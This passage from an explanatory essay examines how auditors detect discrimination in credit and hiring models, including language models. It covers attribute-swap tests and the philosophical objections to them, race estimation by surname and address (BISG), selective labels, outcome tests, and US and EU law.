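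Goyal and colleagues trained the small models on synthetic data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real lender. But those models are closer to a credit model than are the systems behind most of Casper and colleagues' evidence. The first result is also easy to explain, because a selection-rate gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, and seeing inside the model adds little if those outputs are genuine.

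## Does changing a protected attribute measure discrimination?

An auditor with query access can change an applicant's race or sex and see whether the decision changes. US courts often reason the same way. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employers who fired workers for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court described a test that directs judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) find that résumé experiments and much of computer science rely on the same idea, that discrimination occurs when a person's race or sex causes them to be treated worse. Some philosophers and legal scholars reject this idea because they doubt that race can change while everything else about a person stays the same.

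### Why race may not be a switch

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) takes the title of *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* from a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy makes himself up as a white man and a bank lends him $50,000 with no collateral. She accepts that make-up or a fictitious résumé can get round the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but objects that the two applicants in such a test are not otherwise identical, because race affects what everything else about them means.

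Suppose a researcher writes two résumés that differ in the applicant's race but list the same kind of high school diploma. Segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods in US cities with worse schools, so an employer may think less of the Black applicant's diploma. The researcher could give that applicant a diploma from a mostly white school, but the employer might then draw other conclusions. Either way, the researcher is deciding which differences between Black and white lives to cancel out, and there is no race-neutral way to decide.

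*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to causal diagrams. In a well-known 1970s case, Berkeley's graduate programmes accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because more women applied to the competitive ones. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal diagrams, separates a direct effect of sex on admission, which he treats as discrimination, from an effect that runs through choice of department. This assumes modularity, meaning that one route can change while the other stays the same.

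Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the link between maths and men is part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of it. They compare separating the two to asking what effect being Catholic has, apart from Sunday Mass and the Pope. Those things partly make up Catholicism, so no test can isolate its effect from theirs. If they are right, the line between direct and indirect influence depends partly on the auditor's view of what sex or race is.

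The argument is weaker against a credit model with a field for race, because changing that field leaves the others unchanged. Language models are more like Kohler-Hausmann's employer. Because they learned from human writing, changing the name on a résumé may also change how they interpret the diploma.

Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies "important and valuable", but says they reveal discrimination because people already believe that the two applicants deserve the same response. That belief is a moral judgement, which the experiment cannot provide.

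### Changing the signal instead

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had already proposed getting around the problem by studying the decision-maker's perception of race instead of the applicant's race. An experimenter can change what an employer perceives at a definite moment, and whatever happened to the applicant before that moment counts as background. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this approach leaves out all the ways race affected the applicant's life before they applied.

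Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives the most developed defence of swapping. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. The value people place on originals is a social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see what happens to the price. But an experimenter can tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see what they offer. A name on a résumé works in the same way:

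race → name → callback

The test is informative if the applicant might plausibly have had the new name as a member of the other group, and if the names differ only in what they convey about race. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people before choosing names for their résumé experiment. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents didn't perceive them that way.

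In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask what the employer perceives. Studies have found that Black-sounding names also prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. Researchers who add details to rule out those beliefs remove part of the effect of race if the beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black. If they aren't, leaving them in means the study also measures something other than the effect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to say which view they take and defend it.

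That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't refute the argument of Weinberger, who agrees that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves sociological and moral questions. Once those questions are answered, a causal test can show whether the signal changed the decision. The law answers some of them. For example, an employer that rejects Black applicants because it assumes they have criminal records is treating them differently by race, whatever its reason.

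Mossé and colleagues offer a middle position, in which race is a summary of lower-level features. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It is correct to say that it pecked because the object was red, even though the object was a particular shade, because any other red would have had the same effect. Similarly, an auditor might "change race" by changing a name, a college or a dialect. Talking about a single effect of race is safest if these changes all do roughly the same thing:

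effect of each signal ≈ average effect of all the signals

Auditors can check whether this holds.

### Whether different signals agree

Changing a protected attribute often doesn't measure discrimination in language models. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts. In these prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. The study signalled race through a first name, a direct statement, African American dialect, or an earlier conversation with a user from that group.

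The type of signal affected the models' responses more than the user's group did. Responses for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the signal type was the same, compared with about 0.66 for the same group with different signal types. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave significant racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the racial gap in 32.4% of cases, and about the direction of the gap between men and women in 22.6%.

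These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. With so many prompts, even tiny gaps can be statistically significant, and most of the gaps for names were close to zero. The results for names also rarely differed from the majority result, though that may be partly because the study used three lists of names. The models were giving advice to users, so the findings may not carry over to ranking job applicants.

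A bigger problem for auditors is that a signal can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't infer race from it. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from dialect. Yet dialect changed OLMo2's advice more than it changed the other two models' advice, probably because OLMo2 was responding to the wording itself. Users who write in that dialect still get different advice, but an auditor who attributed this to perceived race would be wrong.

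Names have a similar problem because they also suggest class and age. Mildred, for example, sounds older than Madison. If an auditor's Black and white names were popular in different decades, swapping them may partly measure age discrimination.

Evidence also suggests that different signals can affect a model's decisions by indicating race. Karvonen and Marks used invented prompts to find the pattern in several open models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white people, then neutralised it. This also narrowed the gap between applicants in alumni networks at historically Black colleges and those in networks at mostly white ones, even though no names were involved. If the models had been reacting only to the colleges' prestige, removing the pattern for race should have made little difference. The test required access to the models' internals, so an auditor who could only query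 them could not repeat it.

### Whether the bias survives realistic conditions

The bias that Karvonen and Marks found in realistic prompts also varied unpredictably with the prompt. A description of Meta and its culture raised Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same description. The gaps were similar after the researchers deleted the phrases expressing Meta's enthusiasm for diversity, so those phrases did not explain the bias. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought bias back.

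More realistic prompts do not always produce more bias. Karvonen and Marks acknowledged that their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared ten sets of names and found little or no average bias when models had a clear job description to match against. A job description may give the model something more relevant than the name to base its answer on, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

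The preference for women has been replicated more consistently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in all five models tested with Japanese prompts and résumés in a standard Japanese format, even when the models were told to ignore names and gender. Most of the English-language name-swap tests also found it, but their results on race conflict.

A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to a protected attribute. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models which rank applicants can be about as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or sex as to changes that signal them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) generated almost a million résumé summaries and found that changing the name altered how the model described the same experience, without consistently favouring any group. Auditors therefore need a control, such as replacing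 one white man's name with another's. If that changes as many decisions as replacing a white man's name with a Black man's, the model is unreliable, but the test has not shown that it discriminates by race.

### Impossible applicants and the choice of records

Swapping can produce impossible applicants, as Sliwinski and colleagues warned of probing in general. Morehouse, one of the colleges that Karvonen and Marks used, admits only men. If an auditor changes only the sex on a graduate's résumé, the model judges a woman who went to a men's college, and the auditor learns little about how it treats real women. The auditor could make the applicant more realistic by also changing the college to Spelman, a women's college nearby. But the auditor would then be changing two things, and would face a practical form of Kohler-Hausmann's problem, having to decide which parts of a person's life go with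 their sex.

The result also depends on whose records the auditor starts from. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, examined partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as the auditor sets every record to one age after another. In their simulation of 2,000 job seekers, 63% of one sex and 23% of the other applied for a job. Being older raised one sex's chances of getting an interview and lowered the other's.

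Suppose, for example, a model adds one point per year of age for men and subtracts one for women. In a population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the two effects cancel out, so the plot of age's average effect is flat. If 630 of the men and 230 of the women apply, the plot for applicants rises by about half a point per year. The model is the same in both cases, and neither plot shows that it penalises older women.

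Hansen and Loftus conclude that their results call into question any audit that relies on such explanations without looking inside the model. That seems too strong. In the simplified example, an auditor who plotted men and women separately would find the right answer from either set of records. But the auditor would have to think of doing so, and a single average would not show that it was necessary.

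### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Probing and log audits mostly address different legal questions, so their results can disagree without either being wrong. Changing race on an application can show that the system treats otherwise similar people differently by race, which bears mainly on disparate treatment. Logs show how a rule affects each group in practice, which bears mainly on disparate impact.

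Suppose that a second lender receives the same 200 applications as the lender with two neighbourhoods. It decides by savings, but sets a higher cut-off for group A so that it approves half of each group. Twenty applicants have savings between the two cut-offs.

| | Decisions that change when race is swapped | Approval rates in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| First lender: decides by neighbourhood | 0 of 200 | 70% of group A, 30% of group B |
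| Second lender: separate cut-offs by race | 20 of 200 | 50% of each group |

The first lender would pass a probing audit that only swapped race, but it may have to justify using neighbourhood. The second would pass a log audit, but it has to explain why it applies a different standard to each race.

The methods do not match the legal questions exactly. If the first lender chose neighbourhood to keep out group B, that is disparate treatment, even though swapping race changes nothing. Emails or design documents would be better evidence of this than any query. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note, US employment law also prohibits decisions in which race was a "motivating factor", even if there were others. Suppose a hiring tool requires 70 points, and changing an applicant's race raises their score from 55 to 65. The applicant would be rejected either way, but their race still lowered their score,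 and an auditor who saw only decisions would miss this.

Disparate treatment law protects everyone. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. A screening tool that favours women's names could therefore expose an employer to claims from men.

### The law in December 2026

Disparate-impact liability still exists in US law, but the federal government now largely opposes it. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directed agencies to give such cases low priority and aimed to eliminate the liability as far as possible. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit, and in December the Justice Department repealed its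 disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 2026 Office of Legal Counsel opinion and the EEOC's proposal to rescind its employment guidelines continue the same policy.

None of these actions can repeal a statute. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and workers can still sue under it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. States can go further, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Log audits are therefore less likely to lead to federal enforcement than they were two years ago, but they remain useful in private lawsuits and under state law.

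European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and direct discrimination is much harder to justify. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of a protected attribute, than another person is or would be treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow hypothetical comparisons like the one a swap provides. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

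The EU's Court of Justice does not always treat a protected attribute as something that can be changed in isolation. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, without requiring a comparison with a man. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The court said this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and could otherwise be indirect. The woman who complained was not Roma, and changing one resident's ethnicity would not have changed where their meter was placed. An auditor who tested a European lender only by changing applicants' ethnicity could therefore miss both direct and indirect discrimination.

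### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Part of this dispute is about values, so no experiment will settle that part. Legislators and courts have to decide whether a lender should be held responsible for the effects of segregated neighbourhoods, and auditors need to say which answer they are assuming.

An auditor could test the rest using an employer's actual screening tool, with its real instructions and a year of applications. The auditor would replay each application with several signals of race, and with control changes that don't signal race. If the race signals had similar effects, and larger ones than the controls, it would be hard to deny that the tool was responding to race, however one defines it. If only names had an effect, the auditor should report an effect of names. The auditor could then give every applicant signals of the same race and recalculate the gap in selection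 rates. Any gap that remained would come from other differences between the applicants, including differences in proxy variables.

The language-model studies fall short of this because they tested general-purpose models outside any employer's hiring process. Bommasani and colleagues had millions of real applications to a working system, but the system's models scored applicants on games, so there were no names to swap.

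## What logs leave out: group membership and unobserved outcomes

Many logs don't record applicants' race, and a lender's logs can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. Auditors can estimate what is missing, but only by making assumptions they can't test with the logs.

### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

Marc Elliott and colleagues published Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) in 2009. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which adopted it to check lenders, explains the steps in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014):

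1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 surnames, which gives the share of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic groups.
2. Find what share of each group's national adult population lives in the applicant's area.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / sum of the same product over all groups

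For example, 22.2% of Americans called Smith are Black. California is home to 11.9% of all American adults but only 6.0% of Black adults, so learning that a Smith lives there lowers the probability that they are Black to 16.6%. (In practice the CFPB used much smaller areas than states.) The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames don't predict where they live.

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which people had stated their race. The correlation between the estimated probability of being Black and the stated answer was 0.70, compared with 0.58 using addresses alone and 0.40 using surnames alone. BISG worked better for Hispanic and Asian applicants, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83, but was nearly useless for American Indians, at 0.06. The CFPB left out 12% of the original sample, almost always because the surname was not on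 the list.

Adding up everyone's probabilities gives 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who said they were Black. This is probably because the census describes all adults, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. Some auditors instead count people as Black only if their probability is at least 80%. In this sample, 5,210 people meet that threshold. Of these, 4,630 are Black, so the rule misses 61% of Black applicants. The people it misses are more likely to live in mixed or mostly white areas, so their approval rate may well differ from that of the people it finds.

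### Labelling and weighting

Inferred group labels can exaggerate a disparity, depending on how the auditor uses them. Labelling assigns each applicant to one group, so an auditor who guesses race from address finds a gap of 100 points at the lender with two neighbourhoods, where the true gap is 40.

Weighting divides each person between the groups. Someone from the high-income neighbourhood, where 70% of applicants belong to group A, counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B:

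estimated approval rate for A = sum of P(A) over approved applicants / sum of P(A) over all applicants

The weights for group A sum to 70 across the 100 approved applicants and to 100 across all 200 applicants, so the group's estimated approval rate is 70%. The same calculation gives 30% for group B, so weighting recovers the true gap of 40 points.

It succeeds here because neighbours always get the same decision. Chen and colleagues also consider a lender that favours group B slightly within each neighbourhood:

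| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 73 of 100 |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 27 of 100 |
| Whole town | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true gap is now 10 points. Labelling gives 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. Weighting estimates 59.2% for group A and 40.8% for group B, a gap of 18.4 points.

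Chen and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the error in weighting depends on one quantity:

error in A's estimated rate = −(average covariance between being in A and being approved, among people with the same address) / (A's share of all applicants)

The covariance is positive if members of group A do better than their neighbours from group B, and negative if they do worse. Under the first policy it is zero, so weighting introduces no error. Under the second it is −0.021 in each neighbourhood, and group A makes up half of all applicants, so the estimate is 4.2 points too high for group A and 4.2 points too low for group B. Together, these errors account for the extra 8.4 points.

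Labelling has another source of error, because approval rates differ between neighbourhoods even for people of the same race. A Black applicant in a richer, mostly white area is more likely both to get the loan and to be mislabelled.

If a lender favours group A over other applicants in the same neighbourhood, weighting understates the gap. Chen and colleagues used addresses to estimate race in about 17 million mortgage applications, then checked the results against the race applicants had stated. Weighting understated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while labelling overstated them. Raising the cut-off for assigning a label from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and the overestimate tended to grow.

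Weighting therefore assumes that the lender treats people from different groups alike if they have the same address, which is part of what the auditor wants to find out. Suppose a lender approves every member of group A and nobody from group B. The auditor would see approval rates of 70% in one neighbourhood and 30% in the other, and weighting would turn these into a gap of 16 points, when the true gap is 100. The estimated gap would be smaller than the one for the first lender, which used neighbourhood.

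### Using surnames to separate the groups

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, start from the opposite assumption, that people of the same race have the same chance of approval whatever their surname. The approval rate for each surname is then a mixture of two unknown rates:

approval rate for a surname = P(A | surname) × A's rate + P(B | surname) × B's rate

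Suppose 90% of people with one surname belong to group A, and 20% of people with another do. The lender approves 66% of the first set and 38% of the second. The only rates that fit both figures are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. With thousands of surnames, the auditor uses regression to find the two rates that fit best.

The assumption is more plausible for surnames than for addresses, which often affect credit decisions directly. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, regression gives an impossible gap of 250 points for the first lender, but the correct gap of 100 for the lender that decides purely by race. Weighting is correct for the first lender but fails for the second.

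Surnames can also predict approval within a group. Recent immigrants, for example, may have more distinctive surnames and shorter credit histories than others in their group. Leaving out addresses also makes the results less precise, especially for Black applicants, whom surnames alone identify poorly. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, weighting by ordinary BISG probabilities gave a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in the impact ratio between Black and white applicants. Fisher and colleagues reduced this to 2.2 points, but they had also adjusted the race probabilities for income, so the regression may not account for all of the improvement. All three work for Stratyfy, a software company that serves lenders.

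### The argument over car loans

In the United States, a car dealer who arranges a loan can often add a markup to the lender's interest rate. The CFPB used BISG to check whether these markups differed by race, and its analysis supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane responded with a study for the American Financial Services Association, an industry group. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology*, the study tested BISG on mortgage applicants of known race and found significant bias and high error rates. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) reports that Baines and Courchane also tried and failed to reproduce the CFPB's measure from its published code. F&I and Showroom's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker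 Reports* (2015) reports that the newspaper American Banker obtained internal documents that year in which CFPB officials acknowledged that the method might overestimate disparities.

One of the main findings in the critics' study concerned an 80% cut-off, but the CFPB had already rejected cut-offs and said that it used the probabilities directly. It expected cut-offs to make gaps look smaller, because random mislabelling blurs the difference between groups. Chen and colleagues' results show that this can be wrong, because mislabelled people are not a random selection and the decisions they receive may differ from everyone else's in a way that widens the apparent gap.

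The CFPB's white paper did not explain how the agency calculated a disparity from probabilities. Fisher and colleagues note that a later researcher assumed the CFPB had used the probabilities in a regression. If so, it could have overestimated disparities wherever markups depended on the borrower's neighbourhood. They cite a simulation in which this kind of regression was accurate when lenders charged a fee by race, but materially wrong when the fee depended on incomes in the borrower's area. The true disparity at Ally remains unknown because nobody had recorded its borrowers' race.

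The CFPB has since stopped bringing such cases. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. Its new rule, which took effect on 21 July, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two non-profits sued on 29 October to overturn the changes. The law firm blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because other laws still allow claims. Mortgage lenders already collect data on race, so inferred group labels now matter most for state-law claims about other kinds of credit.

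### Why the data usually allow only a range

An auditor who doesn't want to choose between these assumptions can calculate every gap consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two datasets. One links decisions to surnames and addresses, and the other, such as a census, links surnames and addresses to race. They prove that the two datasets together generally cannot determine the gap between groups, even with unlimited data. The exception is when surname and address perfectly predict either race or the decision.

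The limits follow from simple counting. In a neighbourhood with n applicants, of whom a belong to group A and d received approval:

fewest members of A approved = the larger of 0 and (a + d − n)

most members of A approved = the smaller of a and d

In Chen and colleagues' example, 70 of the 100 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood belong to group A. Under the second policy, the lender approved 73 of the 100. At most 30 of those approvals went to group B, so group A received between 43 and 70. In the other neighbourhood, group A received between 0 and 27 approvals. Group A's overall approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 43%, with group B's at 57%, to 97%, with group B's at 3%. The gap is between 14 points in favour of group B and 94 points in favour of group A.

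| How the lender decides | True gap | Labelling | Weighting | Regression | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood only | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 | exactly 40 |
| Favours B slightly among neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 | 115 | −14 to 94 |
| By race only | 100 | 40 | 16 | 100 | −20 to 100 |

All the estimates in this table use addresses alone. The first lender's range shrinks to a single number because address perfectly predicts its decisions.

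Real data can be just as ambiguous. Kallus and colleagues estimated racial gaps in 14,903 mortgage applications using applicants' county, income or both. The resulting ranges contained the true gaps, but all were wide and included zero. The researchers could not test BISG because the public data omit surnames, which would have narrowed the ranges for some groups.

Their second example, a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, had a clearer result. They used patients' genetic variants, which predict both race and dose well. The range was narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

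Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate of an undetermined gap "spurious", which is too strict if the auditor has good evidence for an assumption. Chen and colleagues point out that weighting is accurate if the auditor predicts race from every input the model uses, since people with identical inputs get identical decisions. An auditor with query access or documentation could establish what those inputs are, but would struggle to find a dataset that records race alongside all of them. The census records race by address, but no public table gives the racial make-up of people with a particular credit history.

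### Asking applicants, or matching their records

The simplest alternative is to ask. Chen and colleagues note that lenders that can't require applicants to state their race may still invite them to, as long as the answer is used only to check compliance. But many people decline. RAND, a research organisation, reports that about a third of applicants for insurance through the US Health Insurance Marketplaces leave the questions on race and ethnicity unfinished.

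Missing answers do little harm if the people who skip the question resemble those who answer it. But suppose half of the group B applicants in the lender's low-income neighbourhood leave it blank, perhaps because they expect discrimination, and everyone else answers. The lender would then seem to approve 30 of 65 group B applicants, or 46%, and the gap would look like 24 points instead of 40. Even so, voluntary answers are useful for checking an estimation method on the organisation's own applicants, who may differ a great deal from the mortgage applicants in the CFPB's test.

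A statistics office can sometimes supply missing data on ethnicity without showing the auditor any individual's ethnicity. The Dutch agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile used students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' address, but not their ethnicity, which the agency did not record. Statistics Netherlands matched the students' records to its population data on people's origins and returned only group totals. The non-profit Algorithm Audit used these totals to show that the agency had disproportionately selected students with a non-European migration background.

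Matching of this kind uses recorded information instead of a guess about each student, so it avoids the errors of labelling and weighting. It depends on a population register that covers the people in the log and records the relevant attribute. Migration background is also not the same as race or religion. Because the auditor receives only totals, they have to decide in advance which comparisons to request. If they later suspect that the problem affects only vocational students in one city, they need another round of matching, and the office may refuse to release figures that could identify someone in a small group.

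### Outcomes that nobody observed

Even perfect records of race would not solve the problem of selective labels. Suppose all 100 people whom the first lender approved repay. The true positive rates also depend on which of the 100 people it refused, 30 from group A and 70 from group B, would have repaid. If everyone refused from group A would have repaid and no one refused from group B would have, the lender approved 70% of creditworthy people in group A and 100% in group B. In the reverse case, it approved 100% and 30%. The gap could therefore be anything from 30 points in favour of group B to 70 points in favour of group A.

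Lenders often train a model on approved applicants and use it to predict how refused applicants would have behaved. This assumes that refused applicants would repay as often as approved ones with the same recorded inputs, which may be false if a loan officer turned people down for reasons missing from the file. If decisions are fully automated, a model with a fixed rule refuses everyone with certain inputs and leaves no similar approved applicants to learn from. For example, if the model refuses everyone in a low-income neighbourhood, the lender has no records of loans there, and any prediction about repayment there is a guess.

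With human decision-makers, auditors can use differences in strictness. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem in 2017, pointed out that lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would detain. If the judges handle similar cases, the later behaviour of those defendants helps auditors estimate what the stricter judges' detainees would have done if released. A single model applied to everyone provides no such variation unless its threshold changes. If a lender approved people who scored at least 600 last year and requires 620 now, auditors can use last year's loans to see how people with scores from 600 to 619 repay, but they still have no outcomes for people below 600.

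### Judging a lender by the loans it made

Outcome tests, an idea from the economist Gary Becker, avoid the missing data by looking only at people who were approved. If a lender applies a stricter standard to group B, the members of group B it approves should repay more often than borrowers from group A. If they repay less often, the test suggests that the lender has been more lenient towards group B.

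Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain why comparing groups' repayment rates can give the wrong answer about discrimination. A lender's threshold determines who only just qualifies for a loan, but a repayment rate averages over all borrowers, including those who qualify easily. If the groups have different distributions of risk, their repayment rates can differ even when the threshold is the same.

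Suppose a lender can judge each applicant's chance of repaying accurately:

| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80 | 20 |
| 86% | 0 | 40 |
| 82% | 20 | 40 |

If the lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, 94.8% of approved applicants in group A and 86.8% in group B will repay. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that the lender favours group B. If the lender instead requires 85% from group B but still only 80% from group A, it refuses 40 people whom it would have approved had they belonged to group A. Group B's repayment rate rises to 90%, which is still below group A's, so the test still suggests that the lender favours group B, even though it is now discriminating against that group.

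Simoiu and colleagues developed a "threshold test", which jointly estimates each group's distribution of risk and the threshold applied to that group. They used it on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, where the threshold was how suspicious an officer had to be before searching a driver. They found that differences in risk between groups could mislead the ordinary outcome test in practice as well as in theory. Their test needs assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, because nobody knows whether the drivers officers did not search were carrying anything illegal.

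Auditors of a scoring model have an advantage over auditors of police officers because the scores are logged and the threshold is known. If the threshold is 620, for example, they can compare borrowers who barely passed, with scores between 620 and 630. If group B borrowers in that band repay noticeably more often than group A borrowers, the lender is in effect holding group B to a higher standard. But a narrow band may contain few people from the smaller group.

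There may also be no true risk for a test to recover. Kallus and colleagues point out that each person either repays or doesn't, so an "82% chance" may only be the repayment rate among people with the same recorded features, which the lender chose. If the lender also looked at rent payments, some of the 40 applicants at 82% might move to 95% and others to 60%. A lender could apply the same cutoff to everyone's estimated risk and still disadvantage group B by using information that describes its members poorly.

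### Making loans to learn the missing outcomes

The only direct way to learn whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, ask how an auditor can do this most cheaply. "Partial feedback" is their term for outcomes that exist only after a favourable decision. Their auditor already has the lender's past records, and can override the refusal of a new applicant and observe the outcome. The cost has two parts:

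audit cost = (processing fee × refused applicants examined) + (loss per default × test loans that default)

Test loans that people repay incur only the processing fee. The auditor wants to know whether the model satisfies equalised odds, which means that its approval rates are the same across groups both for people who would repay and for people who would default. The calculation for people who would repay is:

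share of A's good borrowers approved = (share of A approved and repaid) / (share of A that would repay)

The auditor can get the numerator from past records and needs test loans only for the denominator. In the earlier version of the lender example where half of the low-income neighbourhood would repay, the numerator for group A is 70% and the denominator is 85%, so the lender approved 82% of group A's good borrowers.

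In a simple audit, the auditor lends to every refused applicant until they have observed enough people with each outcome in each group. If group B is small, the auditor wastes money on test loans to group A while waiting for more of group B to apply. With Das and colleagues' first algorithm, the auditor tests one group at a time and skips refused applicants from the others. They prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data. Halving the margin of error still roughly quadruples the cost.

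Their second algorithm does assume that the inputs of people who repay and people who default come from two overlapping distributions of a known type, such as bell curves. The approved applicants show part of each distribution, and the algorithm estimates the rest. After a limited number of test loans, it can estimate the share of good borrowers from applicants' details alone. Buying more of those details, for a small fee each, makes the estimate more precise without causing more defaults.

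In simulations on the Adult Income and law school admissions data, the algorithms cost about 50% less than simpler approaches. On the Adult data, the second algorithm cost much less than the first, even though Das and colleagues did not check that the data fit its assumptions. Its estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the first.

A real audit would be harder than a simulated one. For two groups, a margin of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, the first algorithm's guarantee requires more than 300,000 people who repay, and as many who default, from each group. One of the experiments capped this number at 1,000 to keep the running time manageable. The method also assumes that the auditor knows every applicant's group, which many lenders' records don't show. Outcomes are immediate in a simulation, but a borrower may take years to default on a car loan. The cost formula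 leaves out the harm to borrowers, who may lose their car and damage their credit rating if they default on a loan the lender would otherwise have refused. An outside auditor can't lend the company's money without its agreement, so this method suits a regulator with strong powers or a lender that wants to audit itself.

Replaying logged applications through the model does not reveal unobserved outcomes. An auditor who reruns last year's refused applications with a lower approval threshold will learn which applicants the model would now approve, but not which of them would have repaid.

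### People who never applied

Some of the people a system affects do not appear in its records. Suppose people learn that the first lender never approves anyone from the low-income neighbourhood, so 40 of the 70 group B residents there don't apply. The lender now approves 30 of 60 applicants from group B, or 50%. The gap falls from 40 points to 20, and the impact ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.71, although the lender has not changed its rule and approves no more people from group B than before.

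To detect this, the auditor has to compare the applicants with a wider population, such as census figures for adults in the lender's area. The comparison is rough because people also don't apply for reasons unrelated to the lender, such as not needing a loan. An auditor with query access can submit invented applications from the low-income neighbourhood and confirm that the lender would refuse them, but would have to survey residents to learn how many wanted a loan and gave up on applying.

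## How many queries or records a reliable finding needs

Even complete records can be too few to support a finding. Suppose that in the long run a lender approves 50% of group A and 45% of group B, and an auditor draws a random sample from each group. By chance, the gap in the sample could easily be zero or ten points. To decide how many records to collect, the auditor sets two error rates. A 5% significance level means that if the true rates were equal, the auditor would wrongly report a gap one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that if the gap is real, the auditor will detect it four times in five. With approval rates a and b, the standard calculation is roughly

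records per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

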